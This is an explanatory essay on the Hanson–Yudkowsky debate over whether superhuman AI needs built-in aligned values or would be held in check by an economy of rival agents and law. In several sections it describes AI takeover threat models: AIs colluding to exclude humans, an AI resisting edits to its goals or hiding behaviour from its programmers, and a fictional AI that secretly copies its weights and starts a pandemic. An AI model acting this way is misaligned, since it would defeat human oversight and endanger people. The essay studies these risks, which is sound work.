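# Must advanced AI systems have built-in value alignment, or would a diverse economy of agents constrain them?

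## What is the disagreement about?

Writers on AI safety have argued for almost twenty years about what would keep people safe once machines become far more capable than humans. Imagine, for example, a *superhuman AI*, meaning an AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. It wants more electricity for its computers, and humans own the power stations. It could pay for the electricity, but it would be better off seizing the stations by fraud, hacking or force.

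Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, thinks only an advanced AI's values would stop it from taking human property, such as power stations. In his view, an AI that cares about people in the right way would leave the power stations alone even if nobody could punish it. An AI that doesn't will eventually get past its makers' safeguards, because it is better at finding gaps than they are at closing them. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thinks other agents would constrain it. Many people who could profit from theft don't steal, and usually this has little to do with affection for the victim. Hanson expects many AIs of roughly similar power, which would need property law to deal with one another, so an AI that robbed humans would break the law its own trading partners depend on.

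*Value alignment* is the agreement of an AI's own goals with what humans want or would endorse. An AI can behave well without it, just as a burglar might stay at home only because a police car is outside. Yudkowsky wants AIs to have aligned values, while Hanson would mostly settle for external constraints that make them behave well.

*Friendly AI* is Yudkowsky's name for a superhuman AI designed from the start to have and keep values that are good for humans. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints a November 2008 exchange about the term. Hanson had used "friendly" loosely in a post about what lets one competitor dominate all the others. Yudkowsky objected that he used the word to refer to an AI's terminal values (the things it wants for their own sake) and how it behaves in the end. On his definition, an AI with more power than anyone else can still be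 Friendly, as long as it doesn't kill people or order them about.

The electricity in the example is an *instrumental goal*, something an agent pursues because it helps with almost any final goal. An AI trying to cure cancer and one trying to calculate digits of pi both have a use for power stations, so an AI could come into conflict with humans without hating them. *Value specification* means stating what an AI should value, or teaching it by example, precisely enough for the AI to act on it.

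The remaining terms concern who has power. *Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts days to months, and a slow one lasts years to decades. In a *local takeoff*, one project pulls far ahead of the rest of the world instead of the whole economy advancing together. That project might gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to overcome all its rivals combined. Its AI might then become a *singleton*, a single agent or body that no rival can check. In a *multipolar world*, several or many AIs hold comparable power.

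Hanson's hopes depend on an *agent economy*, in which many AI agents with different owners and goals trade, compete and contract with one another and with humans. (An agent is an AI that acts toward a goal, for instance by running software or spending money, rather than only answering questions.) Such agents could practise *mutual checking* by detecting, reporting, resisting or punishing one another's harmful acts. The obvious failure is *collusion*, in which agents that should check one another cooperate against the people they should serve or protect.

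### Where the dispute came from

Yudkowsky's institute began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. In 2004 he published a proposal for how a Friendly AI might work out what humanity would want. Hanson came to the subject from economics. They shared the blog *Overcoming Bias*, where they argued for about a month in late 2008. The debate ran to more than fifty posts, including a few by guests Carl Shulman and James Miller.

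Hanson opened with an invented company, UberTool, which uses its tools to improve its tools and keeps the results to itself until its costs fall so low that it can dominate most industries. He asked what it would take to make an investor believe in such a plan. The next day he gave the real example of Douglas Engelbart, who had seen by 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools faster. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but in the early 1970s he lost most of his funding and the team broke up. Hanson concluded that effective tools need thousands of small insights, which build up across a large community of makers and users, so a small team with a few big ideas doesn't take over the world.

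Yudkowsky rejected this precedent in favor of the arrival of human minds, after which humans completely dominated their chimpanzee relatives. He thought an AI able to redesign its own mind would be a change on that scale.

According to Kaj Sotala's summary in the 2013 volume, Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on more than their tone suggests. Both thought that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, that its impact would be almost unprecedented, and that some people should be working on how to make it friendly. They disagreed about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go, suddenly and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put it below 1% and Yudkowsky above 10%. Because these are bounds, their actual estimates may have differed by much more than a factor of ten.

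On 9 December 2008 Hanson discussed what the future would inherit from the present. He expected values to keep changing, as they always had. Yudkowsky asked what would be good about a future in which almost nobody valued the good things in it. Hanson answered that software copies of human brains, for example, might be only mildly upset at dying if other recent copies of them lived on, and that this didn't seem terrible to him. Even if the two had agreed on the odds of a sudden takeover, they could still have disagreed about whether a world of drifting values is worth having.

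Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person on 29 June 2011 at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. The question was whether the first movers in an "intelligence explosion", a run of AIs each building a smarter one, would soon control a larger share of their world than the first farmers or industrialists did of theirs. Yudkowsky described his scenario as "a brain in a box in a basement", a small team whose AI becomes smart enough to reprogram itself. Hanson thought this was unlikely but possible, and worth somebody's time. Before the debate, the audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40. Afterwards, it favoured Hanson by 33 to 32, and more people were undecided.

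MIRI published the posts and the transcript together in 2013, but the argument continued. The LessWrong Wiki's page *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* lists another post by Hanson in 2014 and a 2017 exchange over what AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, implied for the dispute. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, warn in *If anyone builds it, everyone dies* (2025) that companies are racing to build a superhuman AI that they won't be able to restrain, and that humanity will not survive it unless the world changes course.

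### Four positions

People who put law and competition ahead of values rely on different mechanisms. Hanson relies on law shared by humans and AIs. David Brin, a science-fiction writer trained in physics, puts more weight on rivalry. He thinks a law protects people only while something prevents any one power from capturing it, and he wants AIs to be numerous and competitive enough to check one another, as rival institutions eventually checked feudal lords. Mark S. Miller, a computer scientist (not the James Miller of the 2008 debate), hopes for a variety of AIs in a system of checks and balances like that of the US constitution.

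Eric Drexler, best known for his work on nanotechnology, doubts that advanced AI will be a single all-purpose mind. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) summarises his model, in which superhuman abilities come from coordinating many AI services, each confined to its own task. There may then be no single agent whose values decide everything.

Salib and Goldstein (2026) defend a view related to Hanson's in the *Virginia Law Review*. They use game theory to argue that under today's law, humans and AIs would each do best to permanently disempower or destroy the other, even though the conflict would badly harm both. To prevent this, they propose letting AIs make contracts and hold property, as corporations do.

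Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, want both safeguards. They think that general intelligence may first appear across a network of narrower agents, none of which has it alone, so checking each agent separately could miss it. Their main defence is therefore the design of the market where the agents meet, with verified identities, reputations, and deposits that a misbehaving agent forfeits. But they also write that the agents "must all be individually aligned". By this they mean something much more modest than Friendly AI, namely the sort of training on human preferences that developers already use, adapted for agents that deal with other agents.

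Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, think that neither safeguard is enough. In their scenario, firms and governments hand work and decisions to AIs because the AIs are more competitive, and firms and governments that hold back lose out to those that don't. Humans end up with little influence over economies and states that no longer need them, without any AI having to seize the power stations. Competition drives this process, and aligning each AI with its designers' intentions doesn't prevent it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, counts Atoosa Kasirzadeh's 2025 work among them.

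| Position | Who holds it, and what they rely on |
|---|---|
| Built-in values are necessary | Yudkowsky and Soares: an AI that has and keeps values good for humans |
| Law and competition matter more than values | Hanson: shared law. Salib and Goldstein: contract and property rights for AIs. Brin: rivalry that prevents central power. Miller: checks and balances among varied AIs. Drexler: many task-bound services in place of one agent |
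| Both are needed | Tomašev and colleagues: a well-designed market whose members are also individually aligned |
| Neither is enough | Kulveit and colleagues: direct protection of human influence, though they know of no plausible plan for it |

### Where the sides divide most

Much depends on the speed of takeoff, and in particular on whether it is local. If one project's AI could outgrow the rest of the world in a few weeks, no agent economy would be strong enough to check it, and the outcome would depend on the values it already had. If many AIs improve at about the same pace, an AI that tried to steal would face others of similar ability that could stop it.

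Hanson and Yudkowsky seem to disagree about more than speed. At Jane Street, Hanson accepted that growth could become very fast across the whole world. He doubted that one team could keep that growth to itself, and he pointed out that a year is a long time in an economy that doubles every month. Yudkowsky had written in 2008 that his argument would still hold if takeoff took two years. When Hanson replied that the world might then have a year to notice the AI and destroy it, Yudkowsky answered that projects have kept secrets for that long before.

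A multipolar world would not have reassured Yudkowsky either, because he expected AIs that rose together to have "no trouble coordinating to cut the legacy humans out of their legal systems". Hanson thought economists understood perfectly well how selfish creatures cooperate under law, though with somewhat more spending on policing.

The other major disagreement is over value specification. Yudkowsky holds that no English sentence like "make people happy" can describe the values a Friendly AI needs, and that testing can't guarantee that the AI has acquired them, but he thinks developers have to solve the problem anyway. Hanson's approach requires much less specification, because a law against theft covers the power stations and people can write it without settling what humans ultimately want. The harder value specification looks, the more attractive law becomes, provided some agents are still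 strong enough to enforce it. After a local takeoff there would be no such agents, and the difficulty of specifying values would only make a good outcome less likely. If specification turned out to be easy, developers could build in good values and keep the law as well, and Hanson and Yudkowsky would have much less to disagree about.

In late 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all offer models near the frontier, and the best downloadable models are some months behind, so the AI industry doesn't look much like a single brain in a basement. Agents work alone or in large teams, and they often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Tomašev and colleagues had put the limit for most models below three hours. But a lead of a few months, which matters little in most industries, could be longer than an entire fast takeoff. Many of the agents may also be copies of a single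 model, so their number may overstate how many different minds there are.

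## Why would a superhuman AI need the right values from the start?

Yudkowsky thinks that only an AI's values can protect people from it in the long run. His reasoning applies to any sufficiently capable agent, whoever builds it and whatever they build it for:

1. Intelligence can serve almost any final goal.
2. Almost any final goal makes resources and survival useful.
3. A capable agent protects its goals from change.
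4. An agent that no one can stop will act on its goals, whatever humans would prefer.
5. So the values an AI has when it becomes unstoppable decide the outcome, and humans get no second try.

The usual names for the two opening claims come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His *orthogonality thesis* is that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so an AI could be brilliant and care only about calculating digits of pi. His *instrumental convergence thesis* is that agents with very different final goals will often pursue the same intermediate ones. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) lists the five that Bostrom discusses: staying in existence, keeping one's goals, becoming more intelligent, improving one's technology and acquiring resources. Drexler also recalls the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarking, around 1990, that even a goal as narrow as playing the best possible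 game of chess could justify turning every available resource into chess-playing machinery.

In this argument, saying that an AI "wants" something means only that it reliably acts to bring that thing about. Suppose programmers offer to edit the pi-calculating AI so that it cares about human welfare instead. The AI judges the offer by what it wants now, and the edit would lead to fewer digits of pi. It therefore has a reason to resist the edit, or to hide whatever behaviour made the programmers want to change it. A Friendly AI, which has good values, would have the same reason to help preserve them.

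As long as people can switch off the pi-calculating AI, it may leave the power stations alone to avoid being shut down. Once nobody can switch it off, only its values restrain it.

### Yudkowsky's version in 2008

Yudkowsky listed his positions, mostly without defending them, in a 2008 blog post called *What I Think, If Not Why*. He expected that an AI would eventually become able to keep improving itself, and would then quickly approach the limits of its hardware. He called this jump "FOOM" and thought it would happen by the time an AI could write its own textbooks on AI theory, and probably much earlier.

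In his default case, researchers with shallow insights build an AI that improves itself haphazardly. Its changes make it more capable, but they may also shift its values. Eventually it becomes smart enough to guarantee the effects of its own modifications, and then "its values freeze (forever)", leaving humanity with a powerful AI that has whatever values the haphazard stage produced.

On this account, an AI may want to protect its goals before it knows how. Good initial values aren't enough, because they could drift before the AI learns how to keep them fixed. Yudkowsky's Friendly AI would therefore never make a change that might alter its values, and its designers would need techniques that maintain that guarantee through a billion modifications in a row.

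He was willing to allow FOOM two years rather than a week, and two years already counts as a slow takeoff. He measured the time in serial operations, the steps a processor carries out one after another. A 2 GHz processor gets through about 10^15 of these in a week, 10^17 in two years and 10^19 in a century, and he called this whole range a narrow window. But he did need FOOM to be local, and his reply to Hanson about keeping the project secret began by saying that they were "still talking about a local foom".

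Hanson also disliked Yudkowsky's proposed protection against a dangerous singleton, which was a benevolent singleton. Yudkowsky wanted this Friendly AI to carry out what humanity as a whole would want on reflection, and he denied that this meant imposing his own values on anyone. Hanson answered that many people would still see the attempt to put such an AI in charge as "an act of war against them".

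### The 2025 version

By the time Yudkowsky and Soares wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, companies were training AIs on huge amounts of data, and the argument had changed to reflect this. Yudkowsky and Soares call modern AIs "grown, not crafted", as Kraus (2025) explains in a review of the book, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the AI performs well, and nobody can tell from the weights how the AI will behave.

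They also argue that training an AI to succeed leads it to pursue goals. A good chess program protects its queen because this reliably helps it win, and an AI that companies train on hard tasks will likewise learn to work toward results. But developers can't choose precisely which results. Evolution selected humans for survival and reproduction, yet they came to crave ice cream and Doritos. Training for helpfulness and honesty might similarly produce an AI that behaves well in training but pursues something very strange elsewhere.

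So ordinary training can now produce the bad values, without the haphazard self-modification described in 2008. Self-improvement still matters in the book's story about an AI named Sable, which secretly copies its own weights, starts a pandemic and then improves itself into a superintelligence.

Yudkowsky and Soares also set a lower standard for success. In *Resources for Chapter 10*, part of the book's online supplement, they define alignment as "getting useful work from an artificial superintelligence", reliably and without a catastrophe. An AI could meet this standard without having values that humans would endorse forever. In 2008, Yudkowsky hoped to build a Friendly AI. But he and Soares now think humanity can't meet even this lower standard with anything like its current knowledge, so they propose an international treaty to stop anyone from building a superintelligence.

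### Why there might be no second try

*AGI Ruin*, which Yudkowsky published in 2022, contains the short version of this claim: "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal". He defends it at length in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), mostly with examples from engineering and war. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.)

NASA's Viking 1 lander could receive software updates by radio, so engineers could correct some faults after it reached Mars. In November 1982 they sent an update meant to protect the battery, but it overwrote the software for pointing the antenna, and they never regained contact. Retraining lets developers correct an AI as the radio link let engineers correct Viking, but it works only as long as the AI can't interfere with it.

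Yudkowsky uses the Mars Observer to argue that tests and experience may not be enough either. NASA lost this $813 million probe in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel vapour had leaked and built up during eleven months in zero gravity, conditions nobody could fully reproduce on Earth. Many small attempts can also add up to one large attempt that can't be repeated. A shoe company can redesign its shoes as often as it likes, but it gets one chance to survive as a business.

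Other AI safety researchers, including Paul Christiano, Sam Marks and Joe Carlsmith, had earlier stressed how much developers can learn from failures that don't end the world. For example, AIs may try to deceive people before they are good at it. One commenter on *Irretrievability* replies that Yudkowsky never denied this, and that the important question is whether developers learn *enough* beforehand. Another commenter calls a try critical if it would probably prevent any later tries.

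The claim is hard to dispute on that definition, but it proves less than Yudkowsky's examples suggest. One example is the Maginot Line, the French border fortifications that failed to save France in 1940, when Germany attacked through the Ardennes forest. As a third commenter pointed out, Germany also had only one try, and its plan worked. Having a single try makes failure permanent, but the likelihood of failure depends on how AIs acquire their values and whether methods that work on weak AIs still work on strong ones.

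### When is "the start"?

For Yudkowsky in 2008, "from the start" meant something close to "before the AI first runs". Before letting the AI modify itself, its designers would need a theory of how it would keep its values. This deadline makes less sense for a trained AI, because its values form during training. Its developers could know in advance which values they wanted, but they couldn't put them in before training.

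They could instead insist that the AI have good values before it is deployed to customers. That deadline might be too late, since a company may already be using the AI internally to do AI research. It might also be stricter than necessary, because developers can retrain a deployed AI as long as they can still switch it off. The numbered argument requires only that the AI have the right values before it becomes unstoppable.

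*The IABIED statement is not literally true*, a critique that refers to the book by its initials, describes how developers might meet this last deadline without any deep theory. They would give their AIs tasks lasting months, catch the occasional lapse and retrain. Several copies of the AI would also check one another's actions. The dangerous step is going from one copy at human speed to billions at a hundred times that speed. A commenter on the critique agreed that this was the core difficulty and expected it to go "horrendously". His evidence was that language models left talking to one another for long periods drift far from anything in their training. They mostly end up talking about spirals, so this is weak evidence of danger, but it is a reason not to assume that a billion copies will behave like one.

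In this scenario, the dangerous moment comes when people run more copies of an AI they already have, without training a new one, so a company could pass the deadline without noticing.

Kraus doubts that there will be a clean break between AIs weak enough to study safely and AIs strong enough to take over. Without one, each generation of AIs could help align the next. Yudkowsky and Soares respond that some generation will still be the first that could kill everyone, and that methods tested on its predecessors may fail. That's true even if progress is gradual, but gradual progress would make the last AIs that can be tested safely much more like the first dangerous ones, so the tests would be a better guide to whether the methods will work.

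### Which premises assume a singleton?

The claim that intelligence can serve almost any goal doesn't assume a singleton, but it only concerns what is possible. It doesn't show how likely a particular AI is to have bad values, because developers don't choose goals at random. Kraus points out that evolution had no engineers to pause the process, test the results and make changes, while AI companies do.

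Resources and survival would also be useful to an AI in a multipolar world, but seizing resources might not be worthwhile if other AIs would retaliate. The pi-calculating AI might do better to buy its electricity, whereas a singleton would have much less reason to pay. An AI that wants power stations would therefore seize them only if it expected to get away with it. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of arguments for catastrophic risk, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) likewise present dangerous power-seeking by advanced AIs as likely "under certain assumptions".

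Any capable agent might try to protect its goals, whether or not it has rivals, but it might not succeed. An AI weaker than its developers could want to keep its goals and still lose them to retraining if the developers noticed the problem. The permanent freeze of goals that Yudkowsky describes requires that no outsider can ever force a change, which comes close to assuming a singleton.

The premise that no one can stop the AI describes a single agent, but it could also apply to a group of AIs acting together. Kraus suggests that billions of other capable agents might resist an AI that tried to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that humans wouldn't be able to steer those agents either, so the agents might cooperate and exclude humans. Kraus answers that alignment may be easier than they think, and that even imperfect alignment might prevent widespread collusion. If so, rivalry among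 AIs would protect humans partly because many of the AIs had tolerable values.

Without a singleton or a group acting like one, the conclusion doesn't follow, because the outcome depends on enforcement as well as values. But people who rely on AIs to check one another still get only one try. There will be a first day when those AIs could overpower humanity by joining forces, and if the checks fail that day, nobody will be able to redesign them.

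### Drexler's objection: services instead of agents

Drexler accepts that intelligence can serve almost any goal, but he uses this against the rest of the argument, because even a superhuman AI could then have a small goal, such as translating a sentence. Google's translation system has no goal beyond that, and owning a power station wouldn't help it. Bostrom's intermediate goals are worth pursuing only for the sake of final goals with indefinite scope and duration. An AI with a *bounded* task, limited in scope and duration, would waste resources by pursuing them, and developers who want fast, cheap results can train it not to.

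*Book Review*, a *Slate Star Codex* blog post about Drexler's report, describes a future Google Translate that would know hundreds of languages and manage complicated multilingual puns, but "in the end, it would just be a translation app."

People want much more from superhuman AI than translation, so Drexler needs to show that bounded services can add up to general ability. He starts with AI research, which is made up of tasks such as designing and testing systems. As AI improves, companies automate more of these tasks, and progress speeds up. The improvement happens across the whole research process, so no AI has to rewrite itself. Eventually the services include developing new services on request, and together they can do whatever a single general agent could. Drexler calls this *comprehensive AI services*. People would then gain little by building an agent with open-ended goals, and if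 someone built one anyway, AI security services could constrain it.

An economy full of such services would still tend to gather resources and preserve itself, as the world economy already does. Drexler calls these tendencies "tropisms", a word for the way plants grow toward light, and denies that they amount to a will. He also doesn't think all the services would be safe. He gives the example of an AI with internet access whose objective is to maximise the flow of money into certain accounts, and which might bet on prices falling and then crash a power grid.

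Drexler (2025), in *Why AI Systems Don’t Want Anything*, extends the case to language models. Evolution kept the organisms that survived to reproduce, so self-preservation underlies everything animals do. Training keeps the weights that perform well on tasks, and an AI's own survival isn't part of the objective. Drexler thinks this is more like breeding dogs than like evolution in the wild. He says training produces *responsive agency*, in which the AI applies its intelligence when someone gives it a task or a role. He grants that AIs can pick up lasting goals in other ways, such as by imitating the humans in their training data or through commercial pressure on their design, but he thinks these goals result from particular conditions and choices, which people can change.

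*What Does AI Want?*, an essay in the philosopher Maarten Boudry's newsletter, sides with Drexler and points out that a language model will sit idle forever if nobody asks it anything. That is true of a chatbot, but it's less reassuring about an agent that somebody has already set to work on a long project.

### Replies from Ngo and Soares

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, replied to Drexler in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He thought it would be hard to make powerful services safe one by one, and hard to combine weak ones into anything that could compete with a single agent.

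He argued that many tasks don't divide neatly. To write his comments, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revise it as he went and draw on broad background knowledge. He couldn't see how separate services would share that work. If many services needed the same abilities, it would be more efficient to build one AI that had them all and could learn new tasks quickly.

Efficiency would also push people out. A chief executive who can't improve on an AI's strategy is unnecessary, and the remaining system might end up with a goal like "maximise shareholder value". Drexler agreed with Ngo that this would be dangerous. Ngo found it plausible that services would take over most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman agent, and thought services were much less likely to cause an existential catastrophe. He worried more about the unified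 agents that would later overtake the services.

Soares argued more bluntly in 2022 that either the separate services would lack whatever makes intelligence powerful, and so wouldn't matter, or one of them would have enough of it to pose the whole alignment problem by itself. He also expected AIs without such limits to end the world before people using limited ones could save it. He acknowledged that he was answering an imagined version of Drexler and might have the real one wrong. His dilemma seems to overlook that Drexler limits the task an AI works on, not the intelligence or knowledge it brings to that task.

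Soares gives a better reason to doubt that the limits would hold. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, he argues that the ability to finish long projects goes along with wanting things. An AI that can get past months of unexpected obstacles has to keep steering toward a result, which is all that "wanting" means here. MIRI similarly treats long-term problem-solving as essentially the same thing as goal-oriented behaviour. Soares agrees that language models don't have preferences that stay coherent over time unless a prompt or the software around them is designed to produce them. But companies that want useful agents have good commercial reasons to write such software.

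This argument shows that a capable agent will want to finish its task, but not that it will want anything afterwards. A year-long project with a fixed budget is still bounded in Drexler's sense, though during that year the agent has some reason to avoid shutdown and acquire more computing power. The bound offers less protection as projects become longer and more ambitious.

### What the agents of 2026 suggest

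*Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) cites an IBM and Morning Consult survey of 1,000 developers of AI for businesses, in which 99% were exploring or developing agents. Exploring takes little commitment, but developers clearly see value in agents. Drexler doesn't see this as evidence against his model, which always allowed for agents with limited tasks. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World* (2026), he writes that systems combining several components have become dominant, and that "agentic" workflows organise work on tasks instead of letting AIs pursue their own goals. He agrees there that an AI persistently pursuing an unbounded goal would tend to seek resources and preserve itself.

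So far, Drexler seems to be right that AIs' tasks are bounded, since even a software job that takes an agent a day normally has an end. But Ngo seems to be right about the AIs themselves. The AI doing that job is usually a general-purpose model that can also translate, do research and give legal advice, which makes it much closer to Ngo's unified system than to a superhuman Google Translate.

In 2019 Drexler gave theorem-proving as an example of intelligent work that needs no agent in the usual sense. Sable, the AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's story, can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, before it begins its takeover. If Drexler is right, an AI could do mathematics at that level without trying to take over the world. But proving a theorem isn't an open-ended goal, so this would tell us much less about an equally able AI that has one.

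Drexler's model fits much of what people now ask AIs to do, but its safety depends on people continuing to ask for tasks with limits. "Run this company and keep increasing its profits" has no natural end, and somebody will probably ask an AI to do it. If other AIs can catch and punish the resulting agent when it steals, people may be safe even if its values are poor. Otherwise, its makers need to know how to specify good values and give it those values before it starts work.

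## Can human values be specified well enough to build in?

An AI's makers can give it good values only if they can convey what those values are. Yudkowsky expects this to be hard because human values have a great many parts, and he thinks leaving out just one could ruin the result.

The philosopher William Frankena compiled a long list of things that people seem to value for their own sake, including life, health, pleasure, truth, beauty, friendship, freedom and novelty. According to *Complexity of value*, nobody could fit the list into a page of computer code, because few of its words have a simple definition that separates the valuable kind from the worthless kind. If goodness has no simple core, as the article proposes, an AI that behaves well in several kinds of situation may still behave badly in a new one. By contrast, an AI that answers many sorts of factual question correctly has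 probably learned a general method that will also work on new questions.

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky argued that leaving out any one of several parts of human values would make the future almost worthless. An AI with almost every human value except boredom might work out the best possible experience and replay it until the end of time. Another might know which feelings people enjoy, but not that the feelings should be about something real. It would feel that it had made a discovery or helped a friend without doing either. A third might make genuine discoveries but not be conscious, so nobody would be there to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky admitted he didn't know whether this was possible.

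Yudkowsky says he would welcome strange beings whose lives he could never understand, so his view is less narrow-minded than it can sound. But he thinks the wish for a strange and varied future is itself a human value, and an AI that pursues only paperclips (the standard example of a worthless goal) won't produce variety by accident. He also doesn't expect every intelligent mind to get bored. An intelligent agent has reason to explore until it finds a good option, and after that it will usually do best by sticking to it. He thinks people keep wanting new things because of the particular way evolution built them.

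In *In Praise of Boredom*, published the same month, Yudkowsky picked out sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the qualities whose loss would be worst. If an alien species had evolved just those few, he wrote, "we might even want to be friends". So even in his view, a fairly rough match with human values could be very valuable if it included the right parts.

### What happens when one part is missing

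Suppose an AI has three units of resources to divide between people's health (x), their comfort (y) and new experiences (z), so that x + y + z = 3. The true value of the result is ln x + ln y + ln z. A natural logarithm rises more and more slowly as its input grows and falls without limit as its input approaches zero, so people gain a lot from the first small amount of each thing and can't do without any of them. The AI's makers forgot about new experiences and told it to maximise only ln x + ln y.

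| Health (x) | Comfort (y) | New experiences (z) | The AI's score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.4 | −0.45 | −0.11 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.5 | 0.45 | −0.25 |
| 1.45 | 1.45 | 0.1 | 0.74 | −1.56 |
| 1.4995 | 1.4995 | 0.001 | 0.81 | −6.10 |

The AI starts from the top row, where new experiences (z) have more than their share of resources. Moving resources to health and comfort at first raises true value from −0.11 to 0, the highest it can go. Anyone testing the AI up to this point would conclude that it had the right values. But the AI's own score keeps rising as it cuts z further, so it continues, and true value falls to −1.56 at (1.45, 1.45, 0.1). Cutting z from 0.1 to 0.001 then adds only 0.07 to the AI's score and lowers true value by about another 4.5. True value has no lower limit.

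Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2020) proved the general result in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, people care about any number of things that compete for limited resources, and the AI's objective covers only some of them. They found the exact conditions under which an AI that keeps optimising an incomplete objective will drive total value as low as you like. They also showed that it can help to make the objective refer to the whole state of the world, so that the AI has a reason to leave the other things roughly as they were, or to let people revise the objective as they go. In the example, people could tell the AI about z once they noticed they were getting bored. Revising the objective only works while the AI still accepts corrections, and Yudkowsky's argument about having no second try gives reason to doubt that it will.

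Other agents could limit the damage too. Suppose publishers and travel companies own some of the resources for new experiences and never let z fall below 0.5. The AI's best option is then (1.25, 1.25, 0.5), where true value is about −0.25. That's worse than where it began, but the loss stops there, without anyone having to specify the value of new experiences to the AI. The floor holds only if someone wants to defend z and is strong enough to do it. If similar training had left the same gap in every AI, and the AIs held all the power, having more of them wouldn't help.

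The result depends heavily on the choice of logarithms. If true value were simply x + y + z, forgetting about z would lose no value, because the total is always 3. With square roots in place of the logarithms, an AI that cut z to zero would lose only 18% of the best possible value. The example shows how bad an omission can be if every part of human value is indispensable, but it can't show whether every part is indispensable, because that depends on facts about people.

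### How close is close enough?

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, doubts that AIs would learn human values with whole pieces missing. She compares values to human faces, which are also complicated, but which image generators learn from photographs without leaving out important features such as noses. An AI that learned everything about human values except boredom would be making an error about as large as leaving out noses, and trained systems tend to make smaller errors.

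A problem with this comparison is that an image generator draws a typical face, whereas an optimiser looks for whatever scores highest, which may be unlike anything in its training data. A commenter on Grace's earlier post *But exactly how complex and fragile* expected any maximiser to find "bugs" in its model of human morality and exploit them. So Grace's point is more reassuring about an AI that behaves as a decent person typically would than about one that searches billions of plans for the best one.

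In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), Joe Carlsmith discusses the general version of this problem, *extremal Goodhart*. Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good guide once people optimise for it. Two slightly different sets of values may agree about familiar cases but disagree widely about extreme ones. Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander's comparison with trains in the San Francisco Bay Area. Between Balboa Park and West Oakland it doesn't matter which line you take, but after that one line goes to Richmond and another to Warm Springs, at opposite ends of the map.

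Carlsmith then asks why this wouldn't also apply to humans. Some of his friends would be happy with a future that repeated one excellent experience forever, or with a pleasant simulation, and by the standard of *Value is Fragile* they would ruin everything. Two utilitarians with slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure would each find the other's ideal future worthless. Taken to its conclusion, this reasoning implies that you can't trust anyone else, or even yourself tomorrow, because you might read a book that changes your mind.

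Carlsmith doesn't accept that conclusion. He thinks plenty of people would produce a much better outcome than a universe of paperclips, and that it's a mistake to focus on what someone would do if they could rearrange all the galaxies, which would be a very demanding test even for a good neighbour.

The test matters mainly for a singleton, since an AI that others can stop doesn't need values that anyone would trust with the universe.

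People also mean different things by "losing the future". *No Easy Eutopia*, from the research organisation Forethought, discusses the view that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of what is possible, so even a very advanced future full of things we care about could fall far short. It calls the best future more than twice as good as another if a 50–50 gamble between the best future and near-term extinction is better than a guarantee of the other. Someone who would turn down that gamble for a merely pleasant future can accept a good deal of error in an AI's values, while someone who would take it will want them almost exactly right.

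### Yudkowsky's answer: coherent extrapolated volition

In *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011), Yudkowsky described the problem of giving an AI human values as solvable, though not simply. He recommended that the AI learn those values in detail and build on them, and never expected programmers to type them out. His earlier *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposed a goal for such an AI. It starts with a man called Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's *volition*, meaning what he would want if he knew the facts, is box B, and handing him box A wouldn't really help him.

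*Coherent extrapolated volition* (CEV) applies this to everyone. The AI would work out what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had spent longer growing up together. It would then act where their wishes agreed.

The part about being better people deals with cases like Fred's plan to murder Steve. Fred says somebody has to stop Steve from hurting others, but his real motive is hatred, and he believes hatred is never a reason to kill. If he hated Steve less, the plan would horrify him, so the AI wouldn't count the murder as something Fred wants.

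Yudkowsky gave three reasons for the AI to be cautious about these predictions. *Spread* is unpredictability in what a person would come to want, *muddle* is contradiction in it, and *distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person today. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. The AI would also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. For example, if people's distant future selves would probably adore cheesecake for reasons nobody can now understand, the AI shouldn't fill everyone's life with cheesecake, but it might stop people from destroying the cheesecakes they have. If humanity's wishes turned out to be too chaotic to predict, the AI should call a programmer or shut itself down.

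An AI that does this must already be safe in an important way. Yudkowsky knew that CEV wasn't a design for such an AI. He thought choosing a goal was easier than finding any way to give an AI a goal without accidentally wiping out humanity.

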